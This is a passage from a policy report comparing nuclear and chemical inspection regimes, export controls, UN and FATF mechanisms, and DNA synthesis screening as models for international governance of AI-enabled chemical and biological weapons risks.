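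Commercial secrecy limits monitoring in a similar way. A drug company may refuse to use a design tool or remote laboratory that keeps its molecules on file, and some businesses have contracts under which an AI developer does not store their prompts. These customers include the laboratories best equipped to make something dangerous, although their own safety officers and managers can notice misuse. A provider could screen each molecule when it arrives and keep only the result, but if the screening missed something, an investigator would have little to examine.

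## Could AI be inspected as nuclear material and chemical plants are?

No international inspector has the right to enter an AI company, read its misuse records or check how it tested a model. Nuclear plants and chemical factories, which also work with dual-use technology, have admitted international inspectors for decades. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several versions of a similar agency for AI, often modeled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection body.

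### Counting nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards depend on bookkeeping. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise to put all their nuclear material under IAEA checks. Each state declares what it holds and where, and each facility records what arrives and leaves. From time to time the staff measure everything on site while inspectors check their work. The books and the stocktaking give a simple balance:

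material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because instruments have errors and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA therefore judges the size of a gap against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235).

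If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Bookkeeping alone could not rule out a diversion there, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

Inspectors also have to notice a diversion in time. The IAEA's timeliness goals roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. They are one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for such material inside spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. In July 2025, weeks after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran of the one-month goal and said that its check of the country's highly enriched uranium was overdue.

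Before 1991, inspectors looked mainly at declared material in declared places. Iraq exploited this by hiding some of its weapons work at a site that inspectors visited regularly. In response, the Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states that accept it to also report activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and to admit inspectors to more places at short notice. The IAEA can conclude much less about states without the protocol. For 31 states that had a full safeguards agreement but no protocol in 2024, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use, according to an IAEA statement carried by Energy Jobline (2025).

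Even a thorough inspection system needs the state's day-to-day consent. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not rule out that nuclear material had been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

### Visiting chemical plants

The chemical industry handles far more material in far more places than the nuclear industry, so weighing every batch would be impractical. The CWC instead requires plants to declare their work above set yearly amounts. The threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals ranges from 1 kg to one tonne, depending on the chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals it is 30 tonnes, and for unlisted organic chemicals it is generally 200 tonnes. Inspectors then visit some of the larger plants to check whether their work matches their declarations and to look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

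The OPCW Secretariat planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and had completed 154, in 37 states, by early October, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). The budget adopted in November by the OPCW (2025) provides for 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027, and allots about €33 million to verification in 2026. India (2025) pointed out that 241 inspections would only restore the level before the pandemic. The OPCW's lack of money now makes it doubtful that it will carry out that many.

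Companies accept these visits partly because the rules protect their trade secrets. Inspectors give notice, normally stay between one and four days, and may look only at what their mandate covers. When they analyse a sample on site, they can set the instrument to report only whether the sample contains chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the rest of its composition stays secret. Researchers who want to inspect AI hope to find a similar technique for computers.

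A CWC member that suspects another of undeclared work can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms, but it must let inspectors inside the perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

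As of July 2025, no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there has been no public sign of a request since then. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called the procedure "uncharted territory". States have preferred special missions that the OPCW arranges case by case, such as those in Syria and Ukraine.

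Sudan is the latest test of chemical weapons inspections. The United States, which has concluded that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in 2024, called for immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). But it does not seem to have made the formal request that would oblige Sudan to let them in, and the OPCW's Secretariat cannot open an investigation by itself. In November the OPCW was still waiting for the results of Sudan's own investigation, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026).

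Governments probably hesitate because a challenge might reveal their intelligence sources, invite a counter-challenge and embarrass them if the team found nothing. Some may also value the power as a threat, but it deters less than the treaty's text suggests because nobody has used it in 29 years. Some of the preparations have also lapsed. By mid-2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on the radio frequencies a team could use.

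### What made inspection possible

Nuclear and chemical inspectors have physical material to count or sample, and no state can make a nuclear or chemical weapon without it. They also know where to look for it. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The OPCW has a harder job because roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. At 210 visits a year, it would need about 24 years to visit each plant once, so it relies on the chance of a visit to discourage cheating.

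An inspector must also be able to tell on site whether something is wrong. The CWC bans chemicals according to purpose, which inspectors cannot observe, but its schedules and tonnages let them check part of the ban, for example by finding out whether a plant made more of a listed chemical than it declared. Nuclear inspectors likewise check whether all the material is still where the state said it would be, while diplomats assess the government's intentions.

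States got benefits in return for accepting inspections. IAEA members can ask for help with nuclear power and medicine, and the agency may not attach political conditions that conflict with its statute. CWC members can trade certain chemicals with each other that they may not sell to non-members, which helped win the chemical industry's support.

The inspection regimes needed the great powers' backing, and the great powers got favourable terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects them only under voluntary offers. The CWC applies the same rules to all its members, but by the time negotiators finished it in 1992, Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The US law implementing the CWC still lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

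### Large training runs

An AI model is a file that anyone can copy while leaving the original intact, so material accounting cannot work for models. The best substitute is tracking the specialised chips that developers need to train large models. A few companies design these chips, and a single manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones.

The number of chips a developer needs follows from the size of the training run:

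chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × seconds of training)

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second in training, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> in 100 days.

| Operations in training | Why the level matters | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---:|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Threshold for a frontier model in California's law | about 29,000 |
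| 10<sup>25</sup> | Level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk | about 2,900 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Approximate scale of ESM3, a large protein model from 2024 | about 290 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | Enough for many specialised design tools | about 3 |

A site with 29,000 chips needs a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity. Such a site can be detected from satellite images or by power companies, and few organisations can afford one. Inspectors of the largest training runs would therefore have chips to count and a manageable number of sites to visit.

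Chips are a poorer measure of danger than plutonium. A thousand chips training a virology model look the same from outside as a thousand choosing advertisements. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also falls as researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, whereas physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), from Epoch AI and MIT, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 23, and a run that now takes 29,000 chips would take about 1,300. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, adding more sites to inspect each time.

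Deciding what inspectors should forbid is also hard, because vaccine researchers want many of the same abilities in a model as attackers do. A threshold can determine who must declare a training run, as the CWC's tonnages do for chemical plants, but it doesn't settle which abilities to forbid. A procedural rule is easier to enforce, because inspectors could check whether a developer had run agreed tests before release and protected the model's files from theft, without having to decide whether the model was a weapon.

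Governments could offer advanced chips or access to leading models in return for inspection. This might attract countries that have neither, but it would offer little to the United States and China, where most of the companies that would be inspected are based. The leading nuclear powers mostly arranged for other countries to be inspected. With AI, the United States and China would have to let inspectors examine the technology in which they compete most fiercely. Both accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but by then neither had much use for chemical weapons.

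### Small design tools

A design tool that can be trained on three chips in a few months meets almost none of the conditions for inspection. A university department may own more computing power than that, and a start-up can rent enough for a few thousand dollars. Satellites would not detect the training, and a list of possible sites would include much of the world's academic biology and chemistry. Scientists already have many of these tools for free, so an agency could not offer access as a reward for accepting inspection.

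The IAEA has a related problem with countries that hold very little nuclear material. It exempts them from most checks, and the older form of the exemption even suspends their duty to submit an initial report on all their material. The IAEA says this significantly reduces its ability to draw credible conclusions about them. The exemption is tolerable because a state with a few grams of plutonium cannot make a bomb. A similar exemption for small AI design tools would be much less tolerable, since a small model may be more dangerous than a large one if it was trained on the right data.

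The largest biological models are a partial exception. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By the arithmetic above, a training run at the biological threshold needs about 29 chips for 100 days. A government can require developers to report runs of that size, but inspectors would have little hope of finding one that a developer hid.

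### Proposals for an international agency

Lewis Ho and colleagues gave an early academic account of the idea in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). They argue that powerful AI creates risks and benefits across borders, and that governments acting separately will neglect some necessary work, such as agreeing on the science, setting common safety standards and giving poorer countries access. Because these tasks can conflict, they outline four institutions: an expert commission, a standards organisation, a partnership to spread access, and a joint safety research project. Only the standards organisation might monitor compliance, and they leave open whether states would join. Their case is stronger for cooperation than for inspection, since countries can share a standard without letting in foreign inspectors.

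In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose a way to avoid sending inspectors into companies. They assume that each government can regulate the firms on its own territory, and that an international body can judge whether it does so properly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, audits how well governments oversee aviation safety but does not license airlines itself. An AI organisation would certify countries in the same way. Certified countries would stop selling specialised chips to uncertified ones and would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from them.

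The trade penalty is the proposal's weak point. AI already goes into so many products that customs officers could not tell which goods to refuse, and few governments would cut off trade with the United States or China. Trager and colleagues can cite the Financial Action Task Force as a precedent, since it gets countries to tighten their money-laundering laws by publicly listing those that fall short. But listing works mainly on countries that need foreign banks, and the United States is too central to the financial system to fear it. For chemical and biological misuse, certification has one advantage over counting chips, because a country's rules could also cover small design tools and the laboratories that use them.

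In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker examined whether AI could be inspected. He reasons that the most advanced AI will still need thousands of specialised chips, that other states can find most large groups of them, and that engineers can develop ways to check what the chips do without exposing secrets. If so, the remaining difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. He recommends building an incomplete system early, with powers that states could quickly extend if they became more worried. The history of nuclear safeguards supports that advice, since the IAEA already had inspectors and agreements when Iraq's programme exposed gaps in its safeguards. But his conclusion applies only to large-scale AI and depends on checking methods that did not exist in 2023.

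The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into supervised facilities. Even this would miss small design tools. Sixteen chips complete about 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 100 days, so a cluster too small to require supervision could train a tool in the monitored range.

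Two proposals from 2026 that deal specifically with weapons risks are less ambitious. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, compares AI companies' in-house weapons specialists to verification officers who answer to a chief executive instead of governments. He wants the law to require every leading developer to submit its weapons-related test results to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. He understates what already exists, since signatories of the EU's code of practice must assess this risk and report to the AI Office. His point is stronger internationally, because the OPCW cannot demand such results from anyone.

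The other came from a conference of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, call for a standing forum in which developers and security experts would decide which new AI abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They reason that companies notice a new ability first but need weapons specialists to judge whether it is dangerous. A forum can begin without a treaty, but it would depend on companies to be candid about their products.

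### Verification through chips

If inspectors cannot tell from outside what a chip is doing, they might be able to check a record kept by the chip itself. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes one such system. During training, each chip would occasionally save a short mathematical fingerprint of the model. The developer would keep a full account of the run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that their fingerprints matched the account, partly by repeating small sections of the training. They would also keep a register of who owned every advanced chip.

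Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. If a developer uses a fraction *f* of its chips for a secret run and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one used in the run is approximately 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 1% of the chips in secret use, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or 300,000.

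This calculation assumes that every chip is on the register and that nobody has tampered with its record. Smuggled chips would never enter the sample, and a government with good engineers might alter the chips that did. A chip can help confirm its own location by answering a signal from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. This check could reveal that a chip had moved to another continent, but not what it was computing.

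Baker and another group of colleagues extended this work in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways of checking: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as programmes for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. Their estimate is encouraging for large data centres, but they warn that many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Millions of advanced chips without these devices are already in use.

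### Secrecy, power and delay

Companies and governments would worry that inspectors might steal a model or its training methods. The chemical industry had similar fears, which the CWC's rules have largely eased. But a leak could do more damage at an AI company, because a thief can copy an entire model in one file, while a chemical sample reveals only part of how a factory works. Shavit's fingerprints are meant to let inspectors compare records without taking the model away, but the inspectors would still need a secure place to repeat parts of the training.

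Others fear that governments controlling an agency that knew where the world's chips were and could stop training runs might use it to protect their own companies or watch their rivals' research. Baker and colleagues accept that verification needs protections against such abuse. The agency could report violations and leave penalties to governments, as the IAEA does when it refers a case to the UN Security Council. That would reduce the danger, but a permanent member of the Council could veto any response.

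A practical objection is that treaties take too long. Formal negotiations on the CWC took about 12 years, and another four passed before it entered into force, while AI developers replace their models every few months. Supporters reply that inspectors could start by counting chips and checking procedures, which change more slowly than models, and improve their technical methods later. This is reasonable if the agency can revise its thresholds without a new treaty, as CWC members can revise the convention's schedules of chemicals.

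### Would inspection reduce chemical and biological misuse?

Both existing inspection systems mainly check states. CWC declarations, which for many chemicals begin at a tonne, would not reveal a private attacker making a few kilograms of poison in a rented building. Similarly, an AI agency could check whether a developer had safeguards but would not see who was trying to get round them.

Inspection could still help with the most capable closed models. An agency could confirm that each developer had tested for weapons-related abilities, kept its filters running and protected the model's files. The national institutes already do part of this, but none can reassure other governments about its own country's companies. Independent confirmation would matter most if competition were pushing developers to test less, because each developer could then see that its rivals were not saving money by cutting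 tests.

Even if inspection made every closed model perfectly safe, an attacker could download an open-weight model instead. CAISI's tests suggest that the strongest open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones. Inspecting closed models would therefore delay attackers by only some months, which DNA suppliers and health agencies could use to prepare.

Inspectors could do more about open-weight models before release, when the developer still has the only copy. They could check that the developer had tested the model with its refusals removed, since any later user could run it that way. Agreeing on what should happen after a bad result would be harder. Unless governments were willing to forbid the release, inspectors would only document the danger. China would have to accept such limits on companies whose success abroad depends on open models, and the United States on companies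 such as Meta and Nvidia.

Inspection would still largely miss design tools and any state weapons programme that used them on a few of its own computers. A government that wanted a new nerve agent could open its large data centres to inspectors and design the agent elsewhere. The existing ban covers that work, and inspectors are more likely to find it through the physical steps that follow than through the computing.

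An international AI inspectorate is therefore hard to justify by chemical and biological misuse alone. It would be expensive and would require the United States and China to open their most valuable companies to inspectors. It would also mostly miss downloaded models and small tools, which are two of the most likely sources of help. The case is stronger if those governments want inspections for another reason, such as fear of losing control of very advanced systems. Checks on weapons testing would then add little to the cost.

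## Which forms of cooperation work without inspectors?

Most international cooperation against chemical and biological weapons happens without inspections. Governments coordinate their export licences, the UN Security Council requires every state to pass certain laws, DNA suppliers check their orders, and scientists from many countries write joint risk assessments. These arrangements cost far less than an inspectorate would, and AI policymakers can learn from the successes and failures of the older ones.

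### Export controls in the Australia Group

The Australia Group is an informal club of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials, equipment and knowledge useful for chemical and biological weapons. It formed in 1985, after a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war revealed that ingredients and equipment had come from several Western countries. The group now has 42 member states and the European Union, according to Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025). Its members include the United States and India but not China, Russia, Iran or Brazil. Australia permanently chairs the group, which has no treaty and decides by consensus.

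The Australia Group's members keep five common lists: ingredients for chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The first list has 89 chemicals, according to the group's *Activities*. A company needs a licence to export a listed item, and each government decides for itself whether to grant one.

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) make it harder for a buyer refused by one member to turn to another. Under their rule against undercutting, a second member may license an "essentially identical" sale to the same buyer only after consulting the first. The second government can still approve the sale, but it will know why the first refused. A "catch-all" rule covers unlisted goods. An exporter needs permission if its government has told it that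 the goods may be meant for chemical or biological weapons, and it must notify the government if it knows that they are.

The group's best-known failure came early, when it emerged in the late 1980s that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Its controls at the time focused on chemicals and did too little about factories. The members then strengthened the controls considerably, and the present guidelines cover the sale of a whole plant as well as its parts.

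Its main success is that many other countries have adopted its lists. Brockmann reports that most states that have introduced export controls since 2004 use some version of them, often by copying the EU's dual-use list, which includes them. Albania and Montenegro formally committed to the group's rules in 2025 without becoming members. A few dozen governments have therefore set a standard for much of the world without negotiating a treaty.

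### Are any AI models under export control?

The group's lists cover software and technical know-how, and its guidelines also apply to "intangible" transfers, such as a file sent by email. In May 2021 the members agreed for the first time to control a kind of biological design software. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, describes it as software that is designed for machines that make or assemble DNA, and that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The American version of the control applies only to software designed for the machines on the control list, according to International Trade Insights' *BIS imposes new export restrictions on software for biological equipment* (2021). It does not cover a protein-design model that runs on an ordinary computer and is not tied to such a machine.

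No government in the Australia Group appears to control an AI model or its weights specifically for chemical or biological reasons. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but on wider national security grounds. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The group's members discussed AI's benefits and risks at their June 2026 meeting, but the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026) mentions no new control on AI.

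A government could still use the catch-all rule to stop a developer from supplying a model to a particular foreign laboratory. But the rule against undercutting does not apply to catch-all refusals, so a developer in another member country could supply the same laboratory without any consultation. Open-weight models are an even larger gap because the lists generally exempt technology in the public domain, and when anyone can download a model, governments have no buyer to check or sale to license.

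The members could list dangerous models by name or ability, but they meet at most twice a year and need consensus, so the list would soon be out of date. Brockmann explains that governments hesitate to list a technology while its characteristics are still changing, and that many prefer the catch-all rule and talking to researchers and companies.

The consultation practice would be more useful for AI than the lists. Governments could agree that if one of them blocks a customer from a biological design tool or a remote laboratory over weapons concerns, the others will consult it before letting their own companies serve that customer. This would work only for commercial services that know who their customers are.

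### The complaint from states outside

Many developing countries object that the group denies them technology. They point out that Article XI of the CWC and Article X of the BWC promise members access to chemistry and biology for peaceful purposes, and argue that a self-selected group should not decide who gets it. China sponsored resolutions on this theme that the UN General Assembly passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024. None of the group's members voted for them. The group replies that its controls are not intended to impede peaceful trade.

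The complaint has some merit. Members discuss refusals in confidence, so a country whose university is refused a fermenter cannot check whether the suspicion was reasonable. Kazakhstan follows the group's rules voluntarily, yet it voted for all three resolutions. India abstained each time, even after joining. The United States and other countries also increasingly use export controls to compete economically, which makes any new restriction easier to distrust.

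Resentment of export controls has also held up the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) talks. A new control on AI would cause less resentment if governments published their criteria for refusing access and offered honest researchers another way to use the model, such as through a supervised laboratory. Publishing the criteria would take little extra work, because the Australia Group already publishes the factors it considers when adding items to its control lists.

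### Resolution 1540

Unlike the Australia Group's rules, Resolution 1540 binds every UN member. The Security Council adopted it soon after the exposure of a private smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to several states. It requires states to outlaw private weapons programmes, police their borders and control exports. According to Brockmann, the resolution created the first international legal requirement for states to have adequate export controls.

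A committee of the Council's 15 members oversees the resolution, helped by a few experts. The Council asked every state for a first report within six months. About 185 of the 193 UN members eventually submitted at least one, a far better record than that of the BWC's annual reports. But the resolution sets no schedule for updates, and many of the reports are years old. The committee compares each state's laws with a long checklist, relying mainly on what the state tells it.

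The resolution's clearest success is that many countries have since passed export-control laws. American and European programmes deserve some of the credit, because they helped these countries draft the laws and train customs officers. The obligation gave governments a reason to ask for help, but many could not have met it alone.

A resolution that works through national laws offered little protection against the Islamic State group, which controlled territory where no government could enforce those laws. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later found that the group had used sulfur mustard, a blister agent, in the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015.

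Weak enforcement is a more common problem. The committee does not investigate violations or punish states, and it decides by consensus, so any member can block criticism of an ally. The Security Council could impose sanctions on a state that ignored its obligations, but it seems never to have done so over missing laws or reports. A government therefore risks little if it passes a law, reports it and doesn't enforce it.

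The resolution's main advantage for AI is that it already exists. The committee could ask states whether they require developers to test models for weapons-related abilities, or suppliers to screen DNA orders. The answers would show which countries have no rules and need help writing them. However, any permanent member could stop the committee from asking, and the committee would learn only what laws exist, not whether anyone obeys them.

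### What the Financial Action Task Force adds

The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 founded it in 1989, and it now has about 40 members. Together with nine regional bodies, it reviews more than 200 countries and territories. Its standards are not legally binding, but governments often take them more seriously than Resolution 1540.

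| | Resolution 1540 | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binds all UN members | None, although governments commit themselves politically |
| Who checks | A UN committee, mostly from documents | Experts from other governments, who visit the country |
| What they check | Whether the laws exist | Whether the laws exist and whether they work |
| Result of a poor record | Usually an offer of help | A published rating and possibly a place on a public list |

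Countries that have serious weaknesses but agree to fix them go on the "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", which includes Iran and North Korea. Banks in other countries then ask more questions about payments, charge more or refuse the business. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its economic output.

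Pakistan is an example of how this pressure works. The task force put it on the grey list in 2018 and gave it two action plans with 34 items in all. Pakistan changed its laws and prosecuted leaders of armed groups that it had long tolerated, and the task force removed it from the list in 2022.

The pressure has also harmed people who did nothing wrong. Some banks dropped whole categories of customers instead of judging each one, which left charities and migrant workers struggling to send money to poor countries. Some governments used the rules as an excuse to restrict organisations that criticised them. The task force acknowledged these effects and began studying them in 2021.

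An AI version would need companies to do what the banks do. DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and vendors of design tools could ask customers in countries with poor oversight for more proof of identity. They would first need an agreed standard for judging a country's oversight, and none exists. If companies responded to a public list by refusing to serve any scientist in a listed country, they would repeat the banks' mistake.

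Peer review would be easier to start without a public list of countries that fall short. Specialists from several governments could visit a country, examine how it oversees developers and suppliers, and publish their findings with the country's reply. Embarrassment would motivate governments less than the risk of losing investment, but the visits would produce better information than the reports countries submit under Resolution 1540.

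### Checking DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA. Most laboratories buy it from specialised companies, which can check an order before making the DNA. This check works whichever AI model gave the advice, including open-weight models.

Companies began screening DNA orders after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening procedure. Software compares each order with known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, employees look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

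Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, calls this system useful but "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it can win customers from one that screens. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for binding rules, reports that in test purchases, several American suppliers shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions.

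Several organisations have tried to make screening easier and more uniform, though none of the measures described here can force an unwilling company to screen. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit launched in Geneva in 2024, offers suppliers a free, open-source screening tool. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists, among other documents, British government guidance and an international technical standard, both from 2024.

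In June 2026 an open letter asked the US Congress to require screening of nucleic acid synthesis orders. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, also calls for suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace orders that looked harmless individually. AI companies have an interest in this approach because it places the cost on another industry, but many DNA suppliers want the same rules.

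### The American rules of November 2026

The United States had a screening framework from 2024, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a new version existed. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026.

A new U.S. policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must screen orders above a minimum length with software that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The companies that provide the screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such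 as the FBI. AI developers mostly lack such a channel for reporting suspicious conversations.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and a violation can count against their whole institution. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

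Biosecurity experts gave the policy qualified support, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays a report from the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought some key wording was vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it.

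The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from suppliers that do not screen. A supplier with many university customers will probably seek certification and may then screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to do either. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market and has asked it to combine two pending bills.

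The policy could also influence suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that requirements for access to the American market may spread screening faster than diplomacy would. This is plausible for foreign companies that want to sell to American universities, but not for those that serve only their home market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures.

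### AI-designed proteins and the repair

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues published a study in *Science* that tested whether DNA screening could detect AI-designed versions of harmful proteins. They used design software to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 known harmful proteins, then gave the corresponding DNA sequences to four screening programs. The programs reliably caught the natural versions but missed many of the altered ones.

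Wittmann and colleagues kept the weakness secret while they worked with the software's makers to fix it. Afterwards, the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals. The team did not make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

The collaboration is the best documented success of this kind of cooperation, because competing companies repaired a shared weakness before the public learned of it. It also shows that screening software needs constant testing. Three staff members at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, warn that AI agents may make further repairs necessary. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They say they would give screening a lower priority if technical change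 made it too unreliable.

The researchers also had to decide what to publish. Publishing all the data would help other scientists check the study and improve their software, but it could also help an attacker. They gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, which sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they would be if misused. Scientists who want access must explain who they are and what they intend to do. Specialists review each request, and the more dangerous tiers have stricter conditions. *Science* accepted this arrangement in place of full publication.

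Other organisations could copy this system. Safety institutes need a way to share secret test questions, and the OPCW would need rules for any map of unlisted chemicals. Tiered access is better than refusing everyone because it lets outside experts find mistakes. But it depends on trust in the organisation that holds the data, and Chinese or Russian scientists may suspect that a Western-funded non-profit will reject them. A publicly known appeals process and reviewers from more countries would help, although they would not prevent an approved user from leaking the files.

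Orders for industrial chemicals are harder to screen than orders for DNA. Software can recognise parts of a pathogen in a DNA order, but a chemical order reveals little about what the buyer will do with the product. A chemical version of the American DNA rules would therefore have to rely much more on identifying customers than on recognising dangerous orders.

### The International AI Safety Report

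Governments also need a common account of what AI can do before they can agree on rules. About 30 of them commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and about 100 experts contribute. UK AISI provides the secretariat. The experts review published evidence but make no policy recommendations.

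The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, concluded that general-purpose models could give some instructions and troubleshooting advice for known biological and chemical weapons, but cautioned that making them also requires materials and practical skill. The second edition, in February 2026, noted that several developers had introduced precautionary safeguards, and cited a survey that found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools.

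The project's main success is that specialists from countries with very different policies have produced a shared text that includes their disagreements. The text is useful to a small foreign ministry, which would otherwise depend on companies or larger governments.

Speed has been harder to achieve. OpenAI announced its o3 model after the experts had finished writing the first edition, and Bengio had to add a note about it. The team has since published shorter updates between editions. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. The experts also work from public evidence, so they cannot use institutes' unpublished tests or governments' classified ones, which may be the most informative about weapons.

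### The UN panel and dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that include every region instead of relying on a few invited governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss such evidence. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

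Neither body seems to have published detailed advice on chemical or biological misuse. Their mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. The panel could therefore study how a terrorist might misuse a chatbot, but not a state weapons programme, even if the programme used the same model. The OPCW's advisers and the planned BWC science mechanism are better placed to cover state programmes.

The UN bodies' advantage is that China, Russia and the developing countries that object to export controls can take part in the dialogue. The United States is their main opponent. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can write its reports without American support, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and the panel would learn more about weapons risk from their unpublished test results than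 from the public literature.

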